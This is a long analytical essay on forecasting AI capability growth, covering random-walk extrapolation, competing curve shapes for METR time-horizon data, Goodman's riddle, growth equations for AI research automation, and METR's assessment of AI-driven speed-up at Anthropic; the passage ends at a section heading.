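METR's interval covers luck in the choice of tasks. It doesn't cover the chance that progress itself runs fast or slow for a few years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a model of this. They work with the cost of a technology and assume that its logarithm, y, follows a *random walk with drift*:

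y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so prices fall by about 10% in an average year, but a rise of 5% or a fall of 22% would not be unusual.

After a bad year, a forecaster using an ordinary fitted line expects costs to return to the line. A random walk model treats the setback as permanent because each year starts from where the last one ended, so its forecasts start from the latest point. AI measurements probably contain both temporary and lasting deviations. A real advance lasts because later models build on it, whereas an overestimate of one model's time horizon has no effect on the next model. Starting a forecast from METR's newest estimate treats its measurement error as if it were lasting progress.

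For a forecast t years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

K² × (t + t² / m)

The t inside the bracket comes from future shocks. Each year adds one with variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so t years contribute K² × t.

The t²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past changes, and the variance of that average is K²/m. Any error in the drift repeats every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large.

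When the forecast looks as many years ahead as there are years of data (t = m), t²/m equals t, so uncertainty about the slope contributes as much as accumulated noise. With ten years of data, noise contributes 5 and slope uncertainty 2.5 at five years ahead. At ten years ahead each contributes 10, and at twenty years noise contributes 20 and slope uncertainty 40.

More frequent measurements don't make the estimated slope more precise in this model. The average of ten yearly changes is the total change divided by ten, which depends only on the first and last points, so monthly data for the same decade would give the same slope. Data from a dozen new AI models in one year can reduce measurement error, but they extend the record by only a year.

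Daniel Kokotajlo has a rule of thumb that one can extrapolate a trend about as far forward as the data reach back. The formula gives this some support. Most of the expected error comes from future shocks, which past data cannot reveal, until the forecast passes that point and error in the estimated slope becomes the larger source. The change is gradual, and at the limit of the rule the standard deviation of the error is already 41% larger than it would be if the forecaster knew the slope exactly.

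In the working-month example, the rule supports using the slow slope. By November 2025, METR's record since 2019 covered nearly seven years, so a forecast for November 2028, three years ahead, is well within that span. The record since 2024 covered less than two years, and a forecast for July 2027 looks 20 months ahead, which is most of that span. A short recent window gives a more up-to-date slope, but forecasters can't extend it as far.

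The rule also ignores K, which is 0.02 for milk in the United States and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in y. A horizon that doubles every 196 days improves by 1.29 a year on this scale, which would make K about 1.0. With seven years of data, the standard deviation three years ahead would then be about 2.07, or three doublings. Someone who expects a horizon of 167 hours in late 2028 would have to give a range of 21 to 1,300 hours, and the actual horizon would still have about a one-in-three chance of falling outside it.

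That calculation is doubtful because none of the costs used to estimate the relation fell faster than 0.84 a year. But even with half as much noise, the range would be about 59 to 470 hours. A short record also makes K uncertain. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for five years of data but adds only 7% for thirty.

### How the model did on past technologies

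Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, polystyrene and wind turbines, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They then *hindcast*, which means they picked a past date and forecast the years after it, using only the five yearly changes before that date. Repeating this gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened.

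The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Once Farmer and Lafond added a single correction for this, the same for every technology, the model matched the size of the errors across almost the whole 20 years and gave roughly the right share of large and small ones. Beyond 11 years there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

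Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. If AI progress behaves like the cost of polystyrene or transistors, a forecaster should use all the data and accept the slower slope. But longer windows gave better forecasts because those technologies improved at fairly stable rates. If the rate of AI progress did change in 2024, data from 2019 would pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies.

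The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved, and a forecaster in the past would not have had the later part. They dropped 13 technologies on this basis, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. But they kept records in which a trend changed abruptly, so the error figures include such breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless.

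A second extrapolation method provides little check on the first. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with date-based ones and found that, in the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Two trend methods that agree about AI may therefore share the same error.

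### Solar panels and clock speeds

Solar panel prices are the best-known success for extrapolation. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Using 33 yearly price changes, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies roughly $0.15 by 2030. They gave a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. That estimate includes a correction for runs of good and bad years, without which the same formula gives about 1%.

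Experts projected a far slower fall in solar costs. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 from the energy models that inform climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Extending the old trend of 10% a year would also have underestimated the fall, but by much less.

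Extrapolation did worse at predicting how much solar power people would use. Farmer and Lafond noted that simply extending past growth would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. The extrapolation was much too fast, though the agency's scenario now looks too slow. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

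Processor clock speeds are a clearer failure. Clock speed is the number of basic cycles a chip completes each second. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That is a 760-fold rise in 26 years, or a doubling about every 2.7 years. Kokotajlo's rule would have allowed a forecast as far as 2030. The trend implied about 620 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached only about 6. As transistors shrank, engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips from overheating.

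The random-walk model would not have given much warning that clock speeds would stall. With the noise that Farmer and Lafond's relation predicts for a technology improving at that rate, and with their correction, the chance of ending up as low as 6 gigahertz is below 1%. The model estimates future shocks from past ones, and the record up to 2004 contained nothing like a permanent halt. A forecast of the number of transistors on a chip would have been much more accurate, because that number kept growing exponentially long after clock speeds stalled.

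## Choosing the shape of the curve

The shape of the curve determines whether the recent doubling time holds, shortens or lengthens. For forecasts several years ahead, it can matter as much as the slope.

### Four curves through the same points

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, fits four shapes to METR's results. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and assumes that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. The first shape is a straight line in ability over time, which means the time horizon grows exponentially. The others are a quadratic curve, which bends steadily upwards, a power law, which can bend either way, and a saturating S-curve, which has a ceiling on ability.

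The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability for each version of a curve and updates it using the data. The dates below are averages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability over time | Adjustable parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
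| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The table includes the 125-year mark because the post treats it as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The one-month dates are later than they would be for a working month of 167 hours, apparently because the reanalysis counts all of the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month, which adds about two doublings.

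The reanalysis compares the four curves by estimating how well each would predict a result left out of the data. Their scores differ by at most about 6 points, which the post treats as a tie. But the linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month mark ten months apart and the 125-year mark 31 months apart, and the saturating curve reaches neither.

Each interval assumes that its own curve is the right one. Someone who saw only the linear row would think the 125-year date was known to within 28 months, but that range excludes the quadratic curve's date of December 2029. To account for doubt about the shape, a forecaster would have to combine the curves with weights. The intervals are also too narrow because, as the post acknowledges, it treats the human working times as exactly known.

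A METR researcher replied that METR's record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole record best. That would favour something close to exponential growth. The post's author then refitted all four curves to the older and newer data together, and their scores were within about 3 points of one another. The older data therefore did not show which curve was best, but they did show a kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

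The reply also raised a dispute about reliability. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so 80% success on a typical three-hour task is easier to reach than 80% success across all three-hour tasks. Using the second, stricter definition, the reanalysis puts 80% horizons about ten times lower, which moves its linear one-month date from February 2029 to October 2030. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the stricter definition but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that rough guesses at how long tasks take people had exaggerated the spread in difficulty, since people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. Resolving this dispute wouldn't help to choose a shape, and the stricter definition widens the gap between the linear and quadratic dates.

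### A ceiling at three and a half hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR dismissed levelling off too quickly. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, the newest from November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. METR had reported that such a curve would have its inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

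Ge and colleagues say little about the ceiling, but it can be calculated from the date of the inflection point. At that point σ equals one half, so the curve is at half its ceiling. In *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) lists METR's estimates from around that time as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. If the curve passed between them, its ceiling was between about three hours and three hours 40 minutes.

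Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, had already exceeded that ceiling when the paper appeared in February 2026. Its estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, though the confidence interval extended well below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

These later figures come from METR's newer task suite, which raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the curve's ceiling of three and a half hours by 55% gives 5.4 hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, far too little to bring Opus 4.6's estimate down to the raised ceiling.

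The S-curve failed despite an excellent fit. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. If a curve gives an early model a horizon of 20 seconds when the true figure is 2, the error is tenfold on a logarithmic scale but only 0.3 minutes on an ordinary one. A 17-minute error on GPT-5, or about 12%, adds thousands of times more to the squared error in minutes. The S-curve therefore fit the newest few models closely, while errors on the rest barely affected its score.

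Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Later measurements rule out their ceiling but not their broader argument, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also fit the new points.

### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Well below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Suppose someone extends the early exponential part of the curve without a ceiling, and call its height E. The S-curve's height is then

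h = E × (1 − h/γ)

so the percentage by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the shortfall is 1% when the horizon is one hour, 10% when it is ten hours and 50% when it is fifty.

METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster could not detect the shortfall from a single model's result until the horizon was around half the ceiling, at the inflection point. Results from many models together might reveal it sooner, but the forecaster has to estimate the slope from the same points, and a slightly slower exponential can also fit points that fall slightly short.

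With only early data, forecasters also can't tell a higher ceiling from a later inflection. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. This is why METR warns that small differences in the data can produce very different ceiling estimates. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. The lack of a slowdown is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it is weak evidence against a high one. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be only 1.6% below the exponential.

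### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues have a second model, which needs a separate test. It divides capability into what a model can do without reasoning and what training it to reason adds:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The base-model term b and the reasoning term r each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models that don't reason, r is zero. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved rapidly and then began to level off just as reasoning became the main source of improvement, and their combined progress looked like one long exponential.

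Ge and colleagues support this with a proof for a simpler case, in which capability is the product of several equal S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a declining rate until the last, and then levels off.

When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add up. An S-curve grows at its full rate when it is far below its ceiling and hardly at all when it is near it. If four such components have the same full rate and flatten one after another, their product grows at about four times that rate at first, then at roughly three, two and one times that rate, and finally stops growing. Over a short period, any part of this curve can look exponential, but on a logarithmic chart the whole curve bends downwards.

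If METR's trend bends at all, it bends upward, since its doubling times have become shorter. A fixed set of equal components can't produce that acceleration. Later components would have to be larger or faster than earlier ones, or new ones would have to arrive more quickly than old ones flatten. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast then depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will occur, which their data can't show.

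The two-component model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026. If GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 had grown at METR's long-run pace, it would have reached about four and a half hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was well above that, so both projections were probably too low, and this error is no reason to prefer either one.

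They differ after July because the component model levels off. The reasoning term, r, is at half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2026. If the base model has nearly stopped improving by then, the total can at most roughly double. The METR line is at a little under seven hours on that date, so the plateau would be no more than about 13 hours, or 21 if the newer suite inflates it by 55%.

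METR's main suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the best later figure is indirect. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest models available in November 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If horizons had doubled every 4.3 months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the newer suite, they would have reached 37 hours that month. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

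This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but less decisive than the evidence against the single S-curve. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's capability index into hours, which assumes that the old relation between the two still holds. Naam rejects such figures as a guide to real work, where he puts the 80% horizon at around 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. A defender of the component model could also add a third S-curve for whatever improved in 2026. The model would then fit the new data, but if it gains a component after every miss, it no longer predicts when progress will level off.

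### Growth that keeps speeding up

Superexponential curves are just as sensitive to small changes. The AI Futures Project's timelines model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. One of the main contributors to METR's original paper notes that changing this parameter alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

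The shape of the curve strongly affects the forecast, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If every later doubling takes the same time, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, ten take about 26 months, and if each takes 20% less, they take about 18. If each takes 10% more time than the last, they take about 64.

Past data would hardly distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first five take 16.4 months in total, a forecaster who assumed a constant doubling time of 3.3 months would get the same total. Along the way, their estimate of the horizon would be off by at most about 25%, which is well within METR's error bars. But the next five doublings would take another 16.4 months at the constant rate, and only 9.7 months if the doubling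 time kept shrinking.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The same METR author thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do tasks of any length, so growth must eventually become superexponential. But this argument does not establish when that would happen, and it could be very late. When the Bayesian reanalysis fitted METR's data with a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the data barely changed the probabilities initially assigned to possible dates. A more specific reason to expect acceleration is that AI may speed up AI research.

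People can dismiss a superexponential curve too soon. One such curve in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the curve. The curve was too fast, as Opus 4.5 reached only 42 minutes in November. But Naam's version of METR's chart has Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only months later than the curve predicted.

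The same ambiguity appears in Anthropic's capability index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the index several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well, whereas METR had estimated that the slope nearly doubled. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), accepts that public models alone could support a single jump with no change of slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Forecasts depend on how much of the rise was a one-time jump, because a steeper slope adds to the lead over the old trend every month.

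### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this problem would remain even with more data. He defined something as *grue* if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds examined later will be green and the second that they will be blue. Past cases support a prediction only once someone has decided which patterns to expect to continue, a problem Goodman called the *new riddle of induction*.

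For AI, an alternative to an ordinary exponential might be a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months until the end of 2027 and then stops doubling. Every measurement up to December 2026 fits both curves equally well.

Goodman answered the objection that the rival contains an arbitrary date by arguing that this depends on the vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

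*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI, using results from 26 models and a flexible curve. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

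A forecaster who measures progress in difficulty and one who measures it in doublings of the horizon will disagree about which trend is straight. If ability rises steadily on the difficulty scale, the horizon jumps from 2 minutes to 30 and then grows more slowly. Ability seems to stall over that same stretch and then pick up if the horizon doubles steadily instead.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than the straight-line versions did, which is a reason to take the flat stretch seriously. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the four-shape reanalysis assumes a linear relation between difficulty and log time. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, some of the apparent shape of progress in the reanalysis may come from the tasks.

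Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*, which means favoring terms, such as "green", that have featured in many successful past predictions. Exponential growth has a good record of this kind in technology forecasting, which gives it some claim to be the default. Entrenchment is a reason to prefer one prediction to another, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferred one will come true. Predictions of exponential growth in processor clock speed also had a good record until about 2004, when that growth stopped.

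### What simplicity is worth

Many forecasters would defend the exponential on the ground that it is simpler. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober worked out what that defence can achieve in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They built on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

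estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k

The log-likelihood measures how probable the curve makes the existing data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Subtracting k corrects for the tendency of extra parameters to fit random errors in that data. Because of this tendency, simplicity helps prediction even if the process being forecast is complicated.

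The formula also penalizes complexity only lightly. A quadratic has one more parameter than a line, so it needs to improve the log-likelihood by only one point to offset the penalty. The saturating curve needs two points. The reanalysis already allows for overfitting by scoring each curve on left-out results, and the four shapes scored about the same. Preferring the line as a tie-breaker is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to choose July 2032 over December 2029.

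Penalizing extra parameters would not have ruled out the S-curve with the ceiling of three and a half hours, either. If the errors are assumed to be normally distributed and equally large in minutes for every model, the S-curve's log-likelihood is about 19 points higher than that of METR's exponential, which easily outweighs the penalty for its one extra parameter. This advantage comes from a wrong assumption about the errors, which are in fact roughly proportional to the horizon.

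Akaike's theorem also assumes that new data come from the same process as the old. That is reasonable when estimating how well a curve would predict one more model from 2024. A forecast for 2032 needs the process to stay the same for years after the data end, and counting a curve's parameters doesn't measure how likely that is. Epoch AI's test on later data is closer to real forecasting, but its main criterion used predictions only six months ahead.

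The formula also doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. If a forecaster fits the date on which growth stops, the formula counts that date as an extra parameter that doesn't improve the fit, so the ordinary exponential scores better. If the forecaster instead fixes the date in advance at the end of 2027, it adds no parameter, and the two families of curves score the same. The objection to the curve that stops in 2027 is that nobody has given a reason for growth to stop then.

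Reasons for choosing one curve over another have to come from an account of how models succeed or fail. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) treats a long task as a series of steps, all of which a model must do well enough. In the simplest version, each step succeeds with the same probability p, so a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Halving the failure rate per step then roughly doubles the horizon, which is the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing. The horizon is 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of steps right, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%.

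This would also explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, which had puzzled Ududec, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the simple version, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% one, so they must rise together. The actual ratio for Opus 4.6 was nearer a tenth, so the simple version can't be quite right. Ududec's fuller model lets the risk build up differently as a task gets longer. It accounted for why certain groups of models did unexpectedly well or badly together in METR's results, but did not account for a similar pattern among the tasks.

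Ududec leaves open which shape comes next, but in the simple version each shape depends on how the failure rate per step changes. If the rate keeps falling by the same percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially. If some errors can't be removed and the rate never drops below 0.1%, the horizon stops growing at 693 steps. If models learn to notice and repair their mistakes, so that fewer are fatal, the failure rate could fall by a larger percentage each year, and growth would be superexponential.

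## Asking what drives the trend and whether it will last

A trend with a known cause deserves more trust than one without, because a forecaster can check whether the cause is still at work. In 2003, the chart of processor clock speeds showed no sign of a break, but a chip engineer who knew that faster chips needed lower voltages could ask how much further voltages could fall.

Knowing what drives a trend also gives forecasters reason to prefer one shape of curve to another. Growth that depends on a company spending several times more each year has to level off when the money runs out. A one-time invention produces a jump, after which the old slope may return. If AI systems do more and more of the research, growth can become superexponential. Any of these could produce the same few points on a chart in 2026. Knowing a cause improves a forecast only if the cause is easier to predict than the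 trend and the forecaster knows roughly how much of the trend it explains.

### Compute, algorithms, data and people

Forecasters usually start with training compute and *algorithmic efficiency*, which measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Research labour matters because people have to find better methods, and data limits how much a model can learn from a given amount of compute.

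Training compute explains less of the recent rise in AI capabilities than many outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from there, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 after three years, over ten times Anthropic's figure. Someone who credited the whole rise to larger training runs could have predicted the trend correctly while being wrong about its cause.

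Compute and algorithms aren't fully separate drivers, however. Researchers need chips to run experiments that test new methods, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Not all of these inputs can keep growing at recent rates. No company can afford to quadruple its compute every year for long. A research staff of 2,000 that doubled every year would pass two million in a decade. The stock of human writing grows slowly. Companies can create more practice tasks for their models, but mostly ones that a computer can grade. Algorithmic efficiency isn't obviously near a limit, though the easiest improvements tend to come first. Sustaining the current pace into the 2030s would probably take a new source of research labour, most obviously AI.

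### A growth equation

A simple equation shows when AI research labour would make progress speed up. Let S be the level of algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research being done:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate once S has risen fourfold. If research (R) stays constant, the growth rate keeps falling as S rises, for any positive β.

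If better AI adds to the research, so that R rises in proportion to S^λ, then the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). It rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The table shows how far S would rise in three invented cases, all starting at a rate equivalent to fivefold growth a year.

| Time | Fading (λ − β = −0.3) | Constant (0) | Accelerating (+0.1) |
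|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7-fold | 5-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 3 years | 20-fold | 125-fold | 730-fold |
| 5 years | 60-fold | 3,125-fold | 12 million-fold |

In the accelerating case, the equation gives an infinite S after 6.2 years. Physical limits would prevent this, but the equation doesn't include them. Forecasters would find it hard to tell the cases apart from the first year's results with the measurements they have.

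### Kwa's eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the researcher Thomas Kwa, puts numbers into an equation of this kind. Kwa wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters against his eight. His growth equation is

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that researchers never wait for it, and that doing more of one task can't make up for leaving another undone. Researchers then spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, the same number of researchers gets through twice as much work, and if it does 90%, ten times as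 much.

A second equation sets how f rises with effective compute:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation spreads from there. AI never reaches 100% of tasks, but each further step in capability removes a similar fraction of the remaining work.

With staff and compute held fixed, these equations give a condition for acceleration:

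α × v × f > β

Kwa's ranges imply that α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so the left side can't exceed 0.23. His lowest value for β is 0.3, so better software alone can't keep progress accelerating anywhere within his ranges. Kwa intended the model to be conservative in this way. AI's contribution makes progress fade more slowly, but the rest of the growth has to come from more chips and more people.

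Kwa's forecast still has a median of 2032 for AI doing 99% of AI research and development, and most of that result doesn't depend on feedback. In the middle of his ranges, AI did 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026. Reaching 99% takes about a two-millionfold rise in effective compute. He starts with efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in September 2031. The full model gives a somewhat later date, largely because he assumes compute grows more slowly after 2029.

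The date depends much more on v, the speed at which automation spreads. With the fastest spread Kwa allows, the same calculation gives the start of 2029, and with the slowest, mid-2034. Kwa calls his values educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on the past, because AI did little AI research before 2025. He still suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim depends on which values of v count as reasonable, and nobody has measured v well.

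The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the prominent forecast it succeeded, *AI 2027*. It attributes a significant part of the difference to assuming that AI will speed up research less before full automation.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence about the size of these speed-ups comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic let them see benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency and internal surveys.

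METR's estimate that the pace has doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible. Other ways of analysing the scores on Anthropic's capability index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap between 2 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or other companies may tune theirs more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration isn't real.

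METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 without AI. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it.

That speedup is large by the standards of Kwa's model. α is about 0.21 in the middle of his ranges, so speeding up algorithmic progress by that factor through labour alone would take an elevenfold increase in effective research labour. Kwa had assumed an increase of between a third and double in January. Perhaps labour matters more than he thought, or AI also helps the company get more from its chips. The estimate of 80% could be too high.

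Anthropic employees do report gains of about that size. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR (2026) had already urged caution about self-reports of twofold and fourfold gains in a note from July.

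Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers have become more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and need code and other work in fixed proportions, their output could only double even if coding took no time, and they would have no use for eight times as much code. So either more code can partly replace other work or much of the extra code is worth little. One reader of Kwa's note thought the second was true of product development, where teams test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

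AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers instead of working alone. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR expects autonomous work to play a larger role soon. It saw no strong evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

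METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months. METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns, so they weren't looking to confirm a prior belief. Zvi adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

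Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Much of the evidence it removed had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show rivals how to go faster. This is a coherent reason, but it leaves the public with METR's judgement about causes and without the evidence to form its own.

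The judgement has practical consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Late reasoning models and rising revenue

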